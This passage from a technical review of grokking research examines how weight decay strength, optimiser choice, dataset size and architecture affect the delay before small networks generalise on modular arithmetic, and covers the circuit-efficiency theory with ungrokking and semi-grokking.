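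Kataria found a weaker effect. The time to generalise was proportional to λ<sup>−0.64</sup>, so ten times the weight decay made it only 4.4 times shorter. The fit leaves out failed runs, and if many of those had weak decay, including them would make the slope steeper. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two tasks at once took about 98,000 steps to generalise at λ = 0.1, and roughly 28,000 to 45,000 at λ = 0.2 and 0.3.

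The gain does not always continue to the top of the range. Manir and Rupa also swept λ for a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, again with three seeds per value:

| λ | Generalised | Mean delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 141,454 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,010 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 12,166 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 42,771 |
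| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 10,583 |

They call λ = 5 the optimum. But with five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. If the five seeds include the three in the table, the other two averaged 91,000 steps at λ = 5. The delay clearly falls as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but these data show no reliable trend from 0.5 to 5.

### A contradiction in an early sweep

The 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues appears to give the opposite result. In an appendix, they vary λ for their transformer with p = 113 and state that larger amounts of weight decay lead to faster grokking. But the figures in the same sentence show grokking getting slower with more decay, taking about 3,000 epochs for λ = 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 for λ = 1, and 20,000 for λ = 3.

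The figures for 0.3 and 3 have almost certainly been swapped. The graph's caption also says that weaker decay gives slower grokking. Swapping them back, ten times the decay makes generalisation 6.7 times faster, close to the factor of 6 in Truong and colleagues' sweep. Anyone who copied the printed figures without the surrounding sentence would conclude that stronger weight decay delays grokking.

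The same appendix shows that the useful range of λ depends on the task. With p = 53, the networks never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that such a small table is easy to memorise with small weights, so favouring the rule takes stronger decay. The amount of data probably matters too, because the networks that Truong and colleagues trained on 50% of the table for p = 53 generalised at λ = 1 after about 2,300 steps. With p = 401 and 30% of the table, Nanda and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.3 to 8. The networks generalised at once at all of them, so there was no delay to shorten.

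### Strong decay: failing to memorise

When weight decay is too strong, networks fail to fit even their training data. In Manir and Rupa's SGD sweep, no network with λ = 0.002 reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps, while networks with λ = 0.0005 reached it by about step 2,000. The limit is abrupt, since λ = 0.001 gave the shortest delay in the sweep.

The weight decay at which grokking stops also depends on the network. With λ = 0.002, Manir and Rupa's two-layer baseline generalised in four of five runs, while four-layer networks with otherwise identical settings failed in all five. Four-layer networks did generalise in all five runs when λ was 0.0005, although they were also wider and had a higher learning rate. Because the failed networks never reached 99% training accuracy, excessive decay is a better explanation than the one Manir and Rupa suggest in their discussion of depth,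 that the networks had become stuck in a memorising solution. Elsewhere in the paper, they also attribute the failures to excessive decay.

Depth plausibly makes a network more sensitive to weight decay because the signal passes through the weights of every layer. Halving every weight roughly halves the signal once per layer, so two extra layers reduce it by another factor of four. The activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output, also matters. At λ = 0.002, none of the four-layer networks with GELU generalised, but two of five with ReLU and three of five with tanh eventually did.

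In Truong and colleagues' sweep, λ = 2 is at the edge of the range where networks generalise. The three networks that generalised there took 43,667 steps on average, about 20 times as long as at λ = 1. Truong and colleagues group these runs with the failures and argue that the decay removed the difference in norm that drives grokking. The average squared norm was almost the same at memorisation (599) as at the end (602), so the successful networks may have memorised and generalised at about the same late moment. If so, strong decay shortened the delay between memorisation and generalisation but made learning much slower overall.

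At λ = 5, the squared norm ended at 232, below the 266 of the networks that had generalised at λ = 1. Small weights therefore don't guarantee that a network has learned the rule.

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit. With λ = 0.001, test accuracy under standard training swung between nearly 100% and less than 5% after the networks had generalised. Raising λ to 0.01 did not stabilise accuracy, because the networks then failed to learn even the training examples.

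### Why λ means different things under different optimisers

Zhou and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 was too strong for their models to memorise the training data, while Truong and colleagues found it too weak for theirs to generalise within the time allowed. Comparing λ values between studies means little unless the studies use the same optimiser.

Truong and colleagues tested this directly by training with plain SGD at the settings that worked for AdamW, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. All five AdamW networks generalised, and none of the SGD networks memorised. The SGD networks' weights shrank almost to zero, with a squared norm of 0.00004. Halving the decay, to account for two common definitions of λ, did not change the outcome. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports the same contrast with three AdamW seeds, and notes that it did not test SGD with momentum or for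 longer than 20,000 steps.

Manir and Rupa's SGD networks grokked reliably with weight decay λ between 0.0001 and 0.001. This suggests that λ = 1 is hundreds of times too strong for SGD, a simpler conclusion than Truong and colleagues' that grokking needs an optimiser that can memorise despite the decay, as AdamW can.

The reason lies in what the decay has to balance. A weight stops shrinking when the push from the gradient equals the pull towards zero:

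$$\text{SGD:}\quad \lambda|\theta| = |g| \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW:}\quad \lambda|\theta| = |\hat g|,\quad |\hat g| \lesssim 1$$

Here g is the gradient for that weight, and ĝ is that gradient divided by its typical recent size, as AdamW does. If the gradient is steady at 0.001 and λ = 1, the weight settles at only 0.001 under SGD but at about 1 under AdamW. SGD would need λ = 0.001 for the weight to settle at 1. Under SGD, shrinking can also lead to more shrinking, because the gradient for one layer depends on the weights in the others. When all the weights shrink, the gradients that might restore them shrink too. The gradient part of AdamW's update stays about the same size however small the gradient becomes.

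How much weight decay shrinks the weights at each step also depends on the learning rate and momentum. Manir and Rupa state that their transformer needed 5,000 times as much weight decay as their SGD network, comparing λ = 5 with λ = 0.001, but the ratio in shrinkage per step is only about 17. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 5, AdamW shrinks each weight by 0.5% per step. SGD with a learning rate of 0.03 and λ = 0.001 shrinks it by 0.003%, but momentum of 0.9 raises this to about 0.03%, because the usual implementation carries over the decay along with the gradient. The transformer did equally well over five seeds with λ = 1, which shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step and lowers the ratio to about 3.

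Adam behaves differently when the decay is added to the gradient, because multiplying both by the same constant changes almost nothing. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested this on addition with p = 31 by scaling the gradient for each neuron. Scaling the decay as well, by the same factor, left the learned circuit unchanged. The effect of λ therefore depends on the size of the decay relative to the gradient. After memorisation the gradient becomes tiny, so even a small λ can make the decay the main part of the sum, which Adam then scales up to a step of normal size.

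This would explain why *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), whose experiments also involve wrong labels, found no evident trend in grokking speed as decay increased under Adam. If the decay already dominates the sum, raising λ further changes little. Stronger decay clearly made networks grok faster under AdamW and under Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

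### Why did one transformer learn at λ = 5 and another fail?

Differences in optimiser cannot explain every disagreement between studies. At λ = 5, Manir and Rupa's transformer generalised in all three runs, while Truong and colleagues' transformer failed to generalise in any of its ten. Both were one-layer models trained on the same task, using AdamW with the same learning rate.

Neither the number of seeds nor the step budget explains the difference. If both set-ups were equally likely to succeed, all three successes among the 13 runs would fall in Manir and Rupa's group of three only once in 286 times. Manir and Rupa allowed 400,000 steps and Truong and colleagues normally allowed 50,000, but the successful runs had a mean delay of only 24,000 steps. Truong and colleagues' networks also failed to memorise, which normally takes a few thousand steps at most.

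The amount of data is a more plausible cause. Manir and Rupa's networks had to fit 1,882 pairs, while Truong and colleagues' had to fit about 4,700. AdamW with λ = 5 keeps each weight below about 0.2, by the balance above. Fitting more examples with such small weights should be harder.

Architecture probably matters too. Manir and Rupa's transformer was four times as wide as Truong and colleagues' network (512 against 128), so it could add up more small contributions. It also used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals entering each part of the network and so offsets some of the shrinking. The formula Truong and colleagues give for their network doesn't include this step. But neither width nor the amount of data can be decisive alone, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer also had a width of 128 and generalised at λ = 8 with about 48,000 training pairs.

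Batch size may also explain the difference. Manir and Rupa used the whole training set at every step, while Truong and colleagues used random batches of 512, which make the gradient fluctuate. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Averaging removes much of the fluctuation, but the estimate of size still includes it, so the push on each weight becomes weaker while the decay stays the same.

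Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, also used the whole training set. Their two-layer networks, trained with AdamW on 40% of the table for p = 97, generalised slowly at λ = 0.1 and faster at λ = 2, but not at 10 or 50. Their learning rate was 0.03, so λ = 2 took 6% off every weight at each step, 30 times as much as the same λ did in Truong and colleagues' sweep, where most runs failed. How fast the weights shrink therefore does not set the upper limit by itself, because a higher learning rate increases the effect of the gradient as much as that of the decay. Training at λ = 50 failed for a more trivial reason, which is that the learning rate times λ is 1.5, so each step subtracts one and a half times the weight and reverses its sign.

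## Why the delay is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay

Once a network has fitted its training data, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero and weight decay is the main thing still changing the weights. Halving the weight decay coefficient λ halves the speed of that change, so any generalization that depends on it takes twice as long. This can be worked out exactly for linear regression.

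### Linear regression with fewer examples than weights

A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. When the model has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly.

The smallest case has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. Suppose the weights start at 6 and −2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are equal, so the difference between the weights stays at 8. They soon reach 5 and −3, which fit the training example. If the true weights are 1 and 1, the right answer for the new inputs 1 and 0 is 1, but the model predicts 5.

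The difference would stay at 8 without weight decay, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero while the gradient keeps the sum close to 2. Both weights therefore approach 1, and so does the prediction for the new inputs.

The same thing happens with any number of weights. The weights split into a part that the training examples constrain and a part u that is perpendicular to every training input. The unconstrained part adds nothing to the prediction for any training example, so the gradient never changes it. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate α only multiplies it by 1 − αλ. If time t is the number of steps times α, then for small steps

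$$u(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,u(0)$$

The squared size of u falls twice as fast, as e<sup>−2λt</sup>. The time it takes to fall from A to ε is

$$t = \frac{\ln(A/\varepsilon)}{2\lambda}$$

With A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 460 time units at λ = 0.01 and 4,600 at λ = 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, those are 4,600 and 46,000 steps. The starting size A matters much less than λ because it is inside the logarithm. At λ = 0.01, raising A from 100 to 10,000 increases the time only from about 460 to about 690 units.

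Fitting the training data takes about the same time at any small λ because the gradient of the training loss drives the fit. In the two-weight example, the error in the sum falls as e<sup>−(2+λ)t</sup> and is negligible after a few time units. Almost all of the time before generalization is therefore delay, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to λ.

### When shrinking the weights gives the right answer

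Removing the unconstrained part of the weights helps only if that part is zero or small in the true rule. Suppose the true weights in the example are 2 and 0, which also fit the training example. Weight decay still leads to weights of 1 and 1, so the model ends up predicting 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, when the right answer is 2.

The error falls and then rises again, because the difference between the weights passes the correct value of 2 as it shrinks from 8 to 0. With λ = 0.01, the model is almost exactly right after about 140 time units.

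In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) states the general condition that, at the weights where training settles, no small change in the unconstrained part can reduce the test error. This approximately holds if the true weights are a combination of the training inputs. Kim also suggests that inputs that vary equally in all directions are sufficient, but they are not enough on their own, because the example with true weights of 2 and 0 still fails.

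Kim also distinguishes the weights that affect no prediction. If an input is always zero, in the training data and everywhere else, its weight shrinks as slowly as the rest of the unconstrained part but does not affect the test error. The total size of the weights is therefore only a rough guide to how close a model is to generalizing.

### Proofs for ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression can show every stage of grokking: the model fits its training data early, and its test error stays high long afterwards but eventually becomes small.

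Their model has m weights and n training examples, with m larger than n, and the weights start at random values with variance ν². Let t<sub>1</sub> be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t<sub>2</sub> the first at which the test error is at most c. With high probability,

$$t_1 \le \frac{n}{2\alpha\mu}\ln\frac{6b^2\lVert\theta_0\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}$$

$$t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\alpha\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/s}+\lVert\theta^*\rVert\right)^2}$$

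Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting weights, θ* is the true weights, and b is the largest possible size of an input. The number μ is small if the training examples barely constrain some combination of weights, and s is the smallest average squared size of the inputs in any direction. Only the second formula contains λ, so the delay grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Larger starting weights raise both bounds, but only logarithmically.

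The theorem requires the random starting weights to be large compared with the true ones, and λ to be small. The number of examples must be at least on the order of b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε², so that the true rule is not too large for the data to determine. For a general target, the theorem guarantees that the test error eventually falls and gives a minimum time before it does, but no maximum. When the target is always zero, Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error, which falls at the rate derived earlier.

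The main experiments used 1,000 weights, 100 examples, a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001. For random inputs like the ones used, the bounds give at most about 1,500 steps to fit the training data and at least about 12,000 to generalise. The measured times changed with λ as predicted.

However, these experiments are a weak test of learning. The inputs are so small that the square of the correct answer averages only 0.001, while a test error below 0.01 counts as generalising, so a model that always answered zero would pass. The runs measure how long weight decay takes to remove the random starting weights. The theorem also covers more demanding targets, but only with far more than 100 examples.

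Weight decay also removes the error from initialization that was permanent in Levi and colleagues' linear model, but the model still learns nothing about the true rule in directions that the training data don't constrain.

### Momentum and the two forms of weight decay

With momentum, each step carries over a fraction β of the previous movement. Kim found that the effect on the delay depends on how the optimiser applies the decay. An L2 penalty adds the decay to the gradient, so momentum carries it over along with everything else. Each pull towards zero acts again at β times its strength, then β² times, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − β). Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly, without this build-up. The number of steps in which the unconstrained part shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, is therefore approximately

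$$\text{L2 penalty:}\quad \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{decoupled:}\quad \frac{1}{\alpha\lambda}$$

With the usual β = 0.9, the L2 penalty shrinks the weights ten times as fast at the same λ. This approximation holds only when αλ is much smaller than (1 − β)².

Kim confirmed the difference in an artificial linear model where every rate can be calculated. Enlarging only the unconstrained part, which leaves all training predictions unchanged, lengthened the delay logarithmically, as the theory predicts. This result is better evidence than a correlation between weight size and delay, because nothing else about the model changed.

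Modular addition also followed the L2 formula. The delay was proportional to (1 − β)/(αλ) raised to the power 1.01, close to the 1 of exact proportionality. However, the theory treats the unconstrained directions as fixed, although a network that learns new features changes them, and it does not cover Adam or the sudden jump in accuracy.

The SGD sweep by Manir and Rupa also fits the dependence on λ, since the product of the delay and λ was nearly constant at the three middle values of λ. With their learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, Kim's time scale is 3.3/λ steps, so the delays lasted about seven time scales. In that time, shrinkage alone would make the weights roughly a thousand times smaller. They shrank only about ninefold, so something must have counteracted the shrinkage.

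### Why the rule extends to nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, the directions that the training data don't constrain change as the weights move, so no single exponential describes the whole process. The delay is still roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, for a more general reason.

The sets of weights that fit the training data perfectly form a curved surface in weight space. Weight decay pulls the network towards zero. If this pull moves the network off the surface, the training error rises and the gradient pushes it back, so the network moves only along the surface, at a speed proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ. With half as much decay, it follows almost the same path but takes twice as long to reach each point. If the network begins to generalise at a particular point on the path, the delay is therefore inversely proportional to λ, whatever the weight norm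 is at that point.

Boursier and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of smooth losses, training has these two phases, first fitting the data and then slowly reducing the norm. Lyu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with large starting weights and small weight decay, and proved that they switch sharply from kernel-like behaviour to learning features. Neither result proves that grokking occurs. Xu and colleagues point out that Boursier's proof does not establish that the first solution generalises badly or that the later one generalises well. According to them, Lyu's proof guarantees only that training approaches a point meeting the necessary conditions for an optimum, which may not be the best solution.

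In classification, the usual loss never reaches exactly zero, so the network only stays near such a surface. The argument is then approximate, and it fails if weight decay is strong enough to compete with fitting the data.

### The L-shaped and U-shaped curves

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) describe the process using only the weight norm. For each norm, they find the weights of that size with the lowest training loss and measure the training and test losses there. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then flat and close to zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm w<sub>c</sub>.

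A network that starts with a norm w<sub>0</sub> well above w<sub>c</sub> is on the flat part of the L. It quickly finds weights of about the same size that fit the training data, but its test loss is high. Weight decay then reduces the norm until it reaches the bottom of the U, which takes a time of

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}$$

This is the earlier formula without the 2, because it uses the norm instead of its square.

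Liu and colleagues tested the idea by training one small network to imitate another on 100 examples. The test loss was lowest when the weight norm was about that of a normally initialised network. Networks whose weights started at half the normal size generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. Those starting at twice the normal size failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with λ = 0.03 and quickly with λ = 1. Between those two values of λ, the time to fit the training data stayed the same, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to λ.

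Networks learning addition modulo p show grokking even with standard initialisation. Liu and colleagues explain this by how the network represents the numbers. If the representation is disorderly, the rest of the network needs large weights to learn on the order of p² separate cases, compared with only about p with an orderly one. The weight norm rises while the network memorises and later falls below its starting value. When the researchers held the norm at a small fixed value throughout training, the delay almost disappeared, which is good evidence that large weights contribute to it.

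The norm still doesn't determine which weights are large. In the two-weight example, the weights 2 and 0 have the same norm as 0 and 2, and both pairs fit the training example. For the new inputs 1 and 0, the first pair predicts 2 and the second predicts 0. Reducing the norm leads to generalisation only if the solutions with smaller norms are also the correct ones.

### A formula for the delay

Truong and colleagues turn the shrinking norm into a formula for the delay:

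$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

V<sub>mem</sub> is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its training data, V<sub>post</sub> is the squared norm after it has generalised, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm falls per step. If every weight simply shrinks, γ is 2αλ. That allows a test with nothing left to fit, using the norms and delays from their weight decay sweep:

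| λ | ln(V<sub>mem</sub>/V<sub>post</sub>) | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,190 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 990 |

Every predicted delay is within about 25% of the measured one. As the weight decay λ rose from 0.1 to 1, the delay became about 12 times shorter, while total training time, which includes memorising, became about 6 times shorter.

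The formula is much less accurate when something other than λ changes. On modular multiplication with p = 97, the delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. The formula predicts roughly 1,600 steps, because the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 20–25% larger than for addition. Truong and colleagues nevertheless say that the larger ratio directly predicts the longer delay.

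The formula also understates the effect of p. With half the addition table used for training, the delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127. The version that Truong and colleagues use, with a fitted γ, predicts a fall from 1,679 to 1,004. The predicted and measured delays are strongly correlated, but the measured drop was more than twice as large.

The prediction fails most clearly for the learning rate. The time to generalise should be inversely proportional to the learning rate, but cutting the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, raised the average time from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of almost 120. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm ratio may depend on the learning rate, but that cannot be the main explanation. Even if memorising took 10,000 of those steps, shrinkage over the other 90,000 would have to reduce the squared norm by a factor of about 65 million.

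#### The assumptions behind it

The derivation treats the gradient as zero while all the weights shrink. In linear regression, this holds only for the part of the weights that the training data doesn't constrain. The gradient keeps the rest large enough to fit the data.

When Truong and colleagues trained with λ = 1, the squared norm fell at a fitted rate of 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would give a rate of 2αλ = 0.002, as the proofs in their appendices imply, so the gradient slowed the decline by about 30%. They instead compare the fitted rate with αλ = 0.001, which omits the factor of 2, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by 41%.

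The derivation also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near its memorising solution. The proof guarantees this only for widths far above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the close exponential fits make up for the difference, but a smooth fall in the norm does not show that the network's outputs change linearly.

A more practical problem is that V<sub>post</sub> is known only after the network has generalised. To predict the delay in advance, Truong and colleagues estimate V<sub>post</sub> from the first 100 steps after memorisation. Over 60 seeds with the same settings, the predicted delay was off by 34.6% on average and too long in 57 cases. The actual delays varied by only about 19% between seeds, so the average delay from earlier runs would have been a more accurate prediction. The method would be more useful if it worked at new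 settings, but this test didn't include any.

#### The parity runs

Truong and colleagues also claim that a network can show a delay only if its norm is larger at memorisation than after generalisation. They tested this on sparse parity, in which the input is a string of 20, 30 or 40 bits and the answer depends on whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. All 15 networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, or slightly earlier. Their squared norms then grew to between 1.6 and 2 times the value at memorisation.

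These runs have no norm gap and no delay, which agrees with the formula but gives little evidence about cause. A network that has already learned the rule when it fits the training data has no separate memorising solution, so its norm at that moment is the norm of a generalising solution. There may be no gap because there is no delay. A stronger test would be to look for networks that generalise late without a fall in norm. The proof does not rule them out, because it assumes that the norm determines when the network generalises. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows that a linear classifier can also generalise late without weight decay, so shrinking weights are not the only possible source of delay.

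### Do networks generalise at a particular norm?

If the L-and-U picture were complete, similar networks should generalise at similar norms regardless of weight decay. Manir and Rupa measured the root-mean-square size of the weights in six networks, with one seed each. The table compares each network's delay with the number of steps that shrinkage alone would take to produce the same fall in size, using Kim's time scale for the SGD networks and 1/(αλ) for the transformers.

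| Network | λ | Size at start | Size when it generalised | Steps by shrinkage alone | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, GELU | 0.002 | 0.372 | 0.0695 | 8,400 | 32,000 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0236 | 14,500 | 54,000 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.0225 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| Four layers, ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0219 | 15,000 | 180,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.126 | 0.0254 | 1,600 | 58,000 |
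| Transformer | 5 | 0.120 | 0.0160 | 400 | 12,000 |

The first network had a width of 256 and the others 512. Manir and Rupa emphasise that the five wider networks generalised at similar weight sizes, averaging 0.0219. They propose that width sets a threshold for weight size, and that a network can reach the generalising solution once its weights shrink below that threshold. On this account, the activation function affects only how quickly the weights get there.

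The five values agree only roughly, with the largest almost 60% above the smallest. The transformers also had nearly three times as many weights as the four-layer networks, so a similar average weight size gives them a larger total norm. When it generalised, the transformer with λ = 1 had a total norm about 1.8 times that of the four-layer GELU network with λ = 0.0005.

The timing fits a threshold less well. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the GELU networks to these sizes in less than a third of the measured delay, and the transformers in about a thirtieth. In all six runs, the weights shrank rapidly at first and then levelled off, and the networks generalised when their weights were near their smallest. The similar sizes may therefore be the level where the gradient balances the decay. A network can stay near that level for a long time while it reorganises its weights, and its norm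 is then a poor predictor of when it will generalise.

The comparison between activation functions also supports this. Manir and Rupa report that ReLU took 6.9 times as long as GELU to generalise at almost the same weight size, but the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At the same λ of 0.0005, ReLU took 3.3 times as long. That is still a large difference for two networks with the same weight decay, the same initial weight size and almost the same final weight size.

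Inverse proportionality still holds despite all this, because it requires only that weight decay sets the speed. The two four-layer GELU networks took 54,000 and 26,000 steps, a ratio close to the factor of two between their values of λ. But λ does not determine how far a network has to go. At λ = 1, the mean delay of Manir and Rupa's transformers was over 40 times that of Truong and colleagues' transformers, despite the same optimiser and learning rate. One likely reason is that Manir and Rupa's transformers trained on a much smaller share of the table.

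## How data and weight decay interact: the circuit efficiency explanation

Weight decay leads a network to the rule only if the rule needs smaller weights than memorising the training examples. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that memorising needs larger weights with every extra example, while the rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. Their theory predicts a minimum amount of data that does not depend on the strength of weight decay, which at first sight contradicts the finding that weight decay lets networks learn from less data.

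### The argument

A network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A circuit is a part of the network that produces these scores in one way, for example by looking up memorised examples or by adding angles on a circle. A network can contain several circuits, and its logits are the sum of their scores.

Getting every training example right does not bring the loss to zero, because the usual loss for classification also depends on the network's confidence. If z<sub>c</sub> is the logit of answer c, the network gives the right answer y a probability of

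$$\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 5 while all the others have 0. The probability of the right answer is then 57%, and doubling the logits raises it to 99.5%. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the logits, which takes larger weights, while weight decay pulls the weights back. Training settles where the two balance.

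A circuit's efficiency is the confidence it yields per unit of weight norm. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, the network can keep the same confidence with smaller weights overall by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Under weight decay, the more efficient circuit therefore grows while the other shrinks.

Which circuit needs less weight depends on the number of training examples. When an example is added, a circuit that computes the rule already gets it right and does not have to change, but a memorising circuit almost always gets it wrong and needs extra weight to store the answer. Memorising takes less weight when there are very few examples, and computing the rule takes less once there are enough. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

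Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at a given level of confidence the rule needs a weight norm of 30, and each memorised example adds 1 to the squared norm.

| Training examples | Norm for memorising | Norm for the rule | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | memorising |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | equal |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | rule |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | rule |

Weight decay of strength λ acts like a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm. With 1,600 examples, the penalty is 800λ for memorising and 450λ for the rule. A larger λ raises both in the same proportion, so the critical dataset size stays at 900.

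None of this would produce a delay if the network learned the rule as quickly as it memorised, because test accuracy would then rise together with training accuracy. The theory must therefore also assume that the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues leave open why it does.

### A simulation with two circuits

To check that these premises are enough, Varma and colleagues built a minimal model from two fixed lookup tables. One gives the right answer everywhere. The other is right on the training set and confidently wrong on the test set. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength w with which each table contributes to the output. A table's weight norm is

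$$P\,w^{1/\kappa}$$

where P is its norm at strength 1. The number κ stands for depth, because doubling every weight in a simple network with κ layers multiplies the output by 2<sup>κ</sup>. In the simulation κ was 1.2, and P was 1 for the rule and 2 for memorising. The starting values made the rule about 40,000 times slower to learn at first.

The memorising table grew first. The rule began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over, so the test loss fell late while the total norm shrank. When Varma and colleagues raised P for the rule to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let the rule and the memorising table learn at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

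They also proved how the two circuits share the work at the lowest possible loss. If κ is below 2, each circuit's strength is proportional to

$$P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so the rule ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as memorising. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. The proof assumes that the circuits give identical logits on the training data and that weight decay is a penalty on the squared norm. All the paper's experiments on real networks used AdamW, which does not apply exactly that penalty.

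### Measuring the two costs

The real networks were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, to measure the weight norm needed for memorising alone. They trained others on large datasets to measure the norm needed for the rule alone, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation method. They varied the weight decay, the seed and the number of examples, and compared the norms of networks with similar logits.

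As predicted, memorising took a larger norm as the training set grew, while the norm for the rule stayed the same. However, results varied considerably between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than networks that used the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights determine which version of a circuit the network finds. For example, some sets of frequencies may be more efficient than others.

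Rohin Shah, one of the paper's two lead authors, later explained how they estimated the critical dataset size, according to Welsh's article for the company Arize AI, *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. Learning the rule usually required a norm of 27 to 33, and memorising reached that range at 500 to 1,000 examples. The critical size would then be about 4–8% of the table. Memorising true answers might require a slightly smaller norm than memorising random ones, because a + b and b + a share an answer. But the difference is small, because among 1,000 random pairs, fewer than a tenth also appear in reverse order in the training set.

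The norm at the moment a network finishes memorising is a poorer measure of the norm that memorising requires. In Truong and colleagues' experiments with p = 97, the squared norm at that moment was about 9,600 for multiplication and 3,900 for addition. Apart from the entries for zero, a multiplication table is an addition table with the symbols renamed, so memorising either should require about the same norm. The difference probably comes from weights that store no answers and that weight decay has not yet removed.

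One run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail fits this explanation. The network had memorised its training data by step 200, when its weight norm was at its highest. From then until step 1,500, the norm fell while both circuits grew stronger, which suggests that the network was shedding useless weights. The test loss started to fall only around step 3,500.

### Ungrokking: losing the rule

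If memorising is more efficient below the critical dataset size, a network that already uses the rule should stop using it when training continues on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Networks often lose old abilities when they are trained on new data, but here the continued training uses only some of the old examples.

Varma and colleagues first trained networks on the whole addition table and then on a small part of it. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed, even though the networks had already trained on them. On intermediate subsets, the networks kept partial accuracy on the removed pairs, around 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs. That range is close to the 500 to 1,000 examples estimated from the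 norms. The agreement is good evidence for the theory because the two estimates come from different experiments.

They also repeated the experiment with several strengths of weight decay. The curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided, as the theory predicts. Nine other tasks, with 100,000 steps of training on the reduced data, gave similar results. In most of them, accuracy dropped at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay.

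*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay generalised but lost this ability after about 10 million steps, even though their training set had not changed. The efficiency theory does not predict this, because it relies on weight decay.

### Semi-grokking: stopping halfway

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network might then end up with either one, or with a mixture that gets only some of the test pairs right, an outcome Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. They chose sizes above their estimate of the critical size because learning closer to it would have taken too long, and relied on chance differences between seeds to make the circuits equally efficient in some runs.

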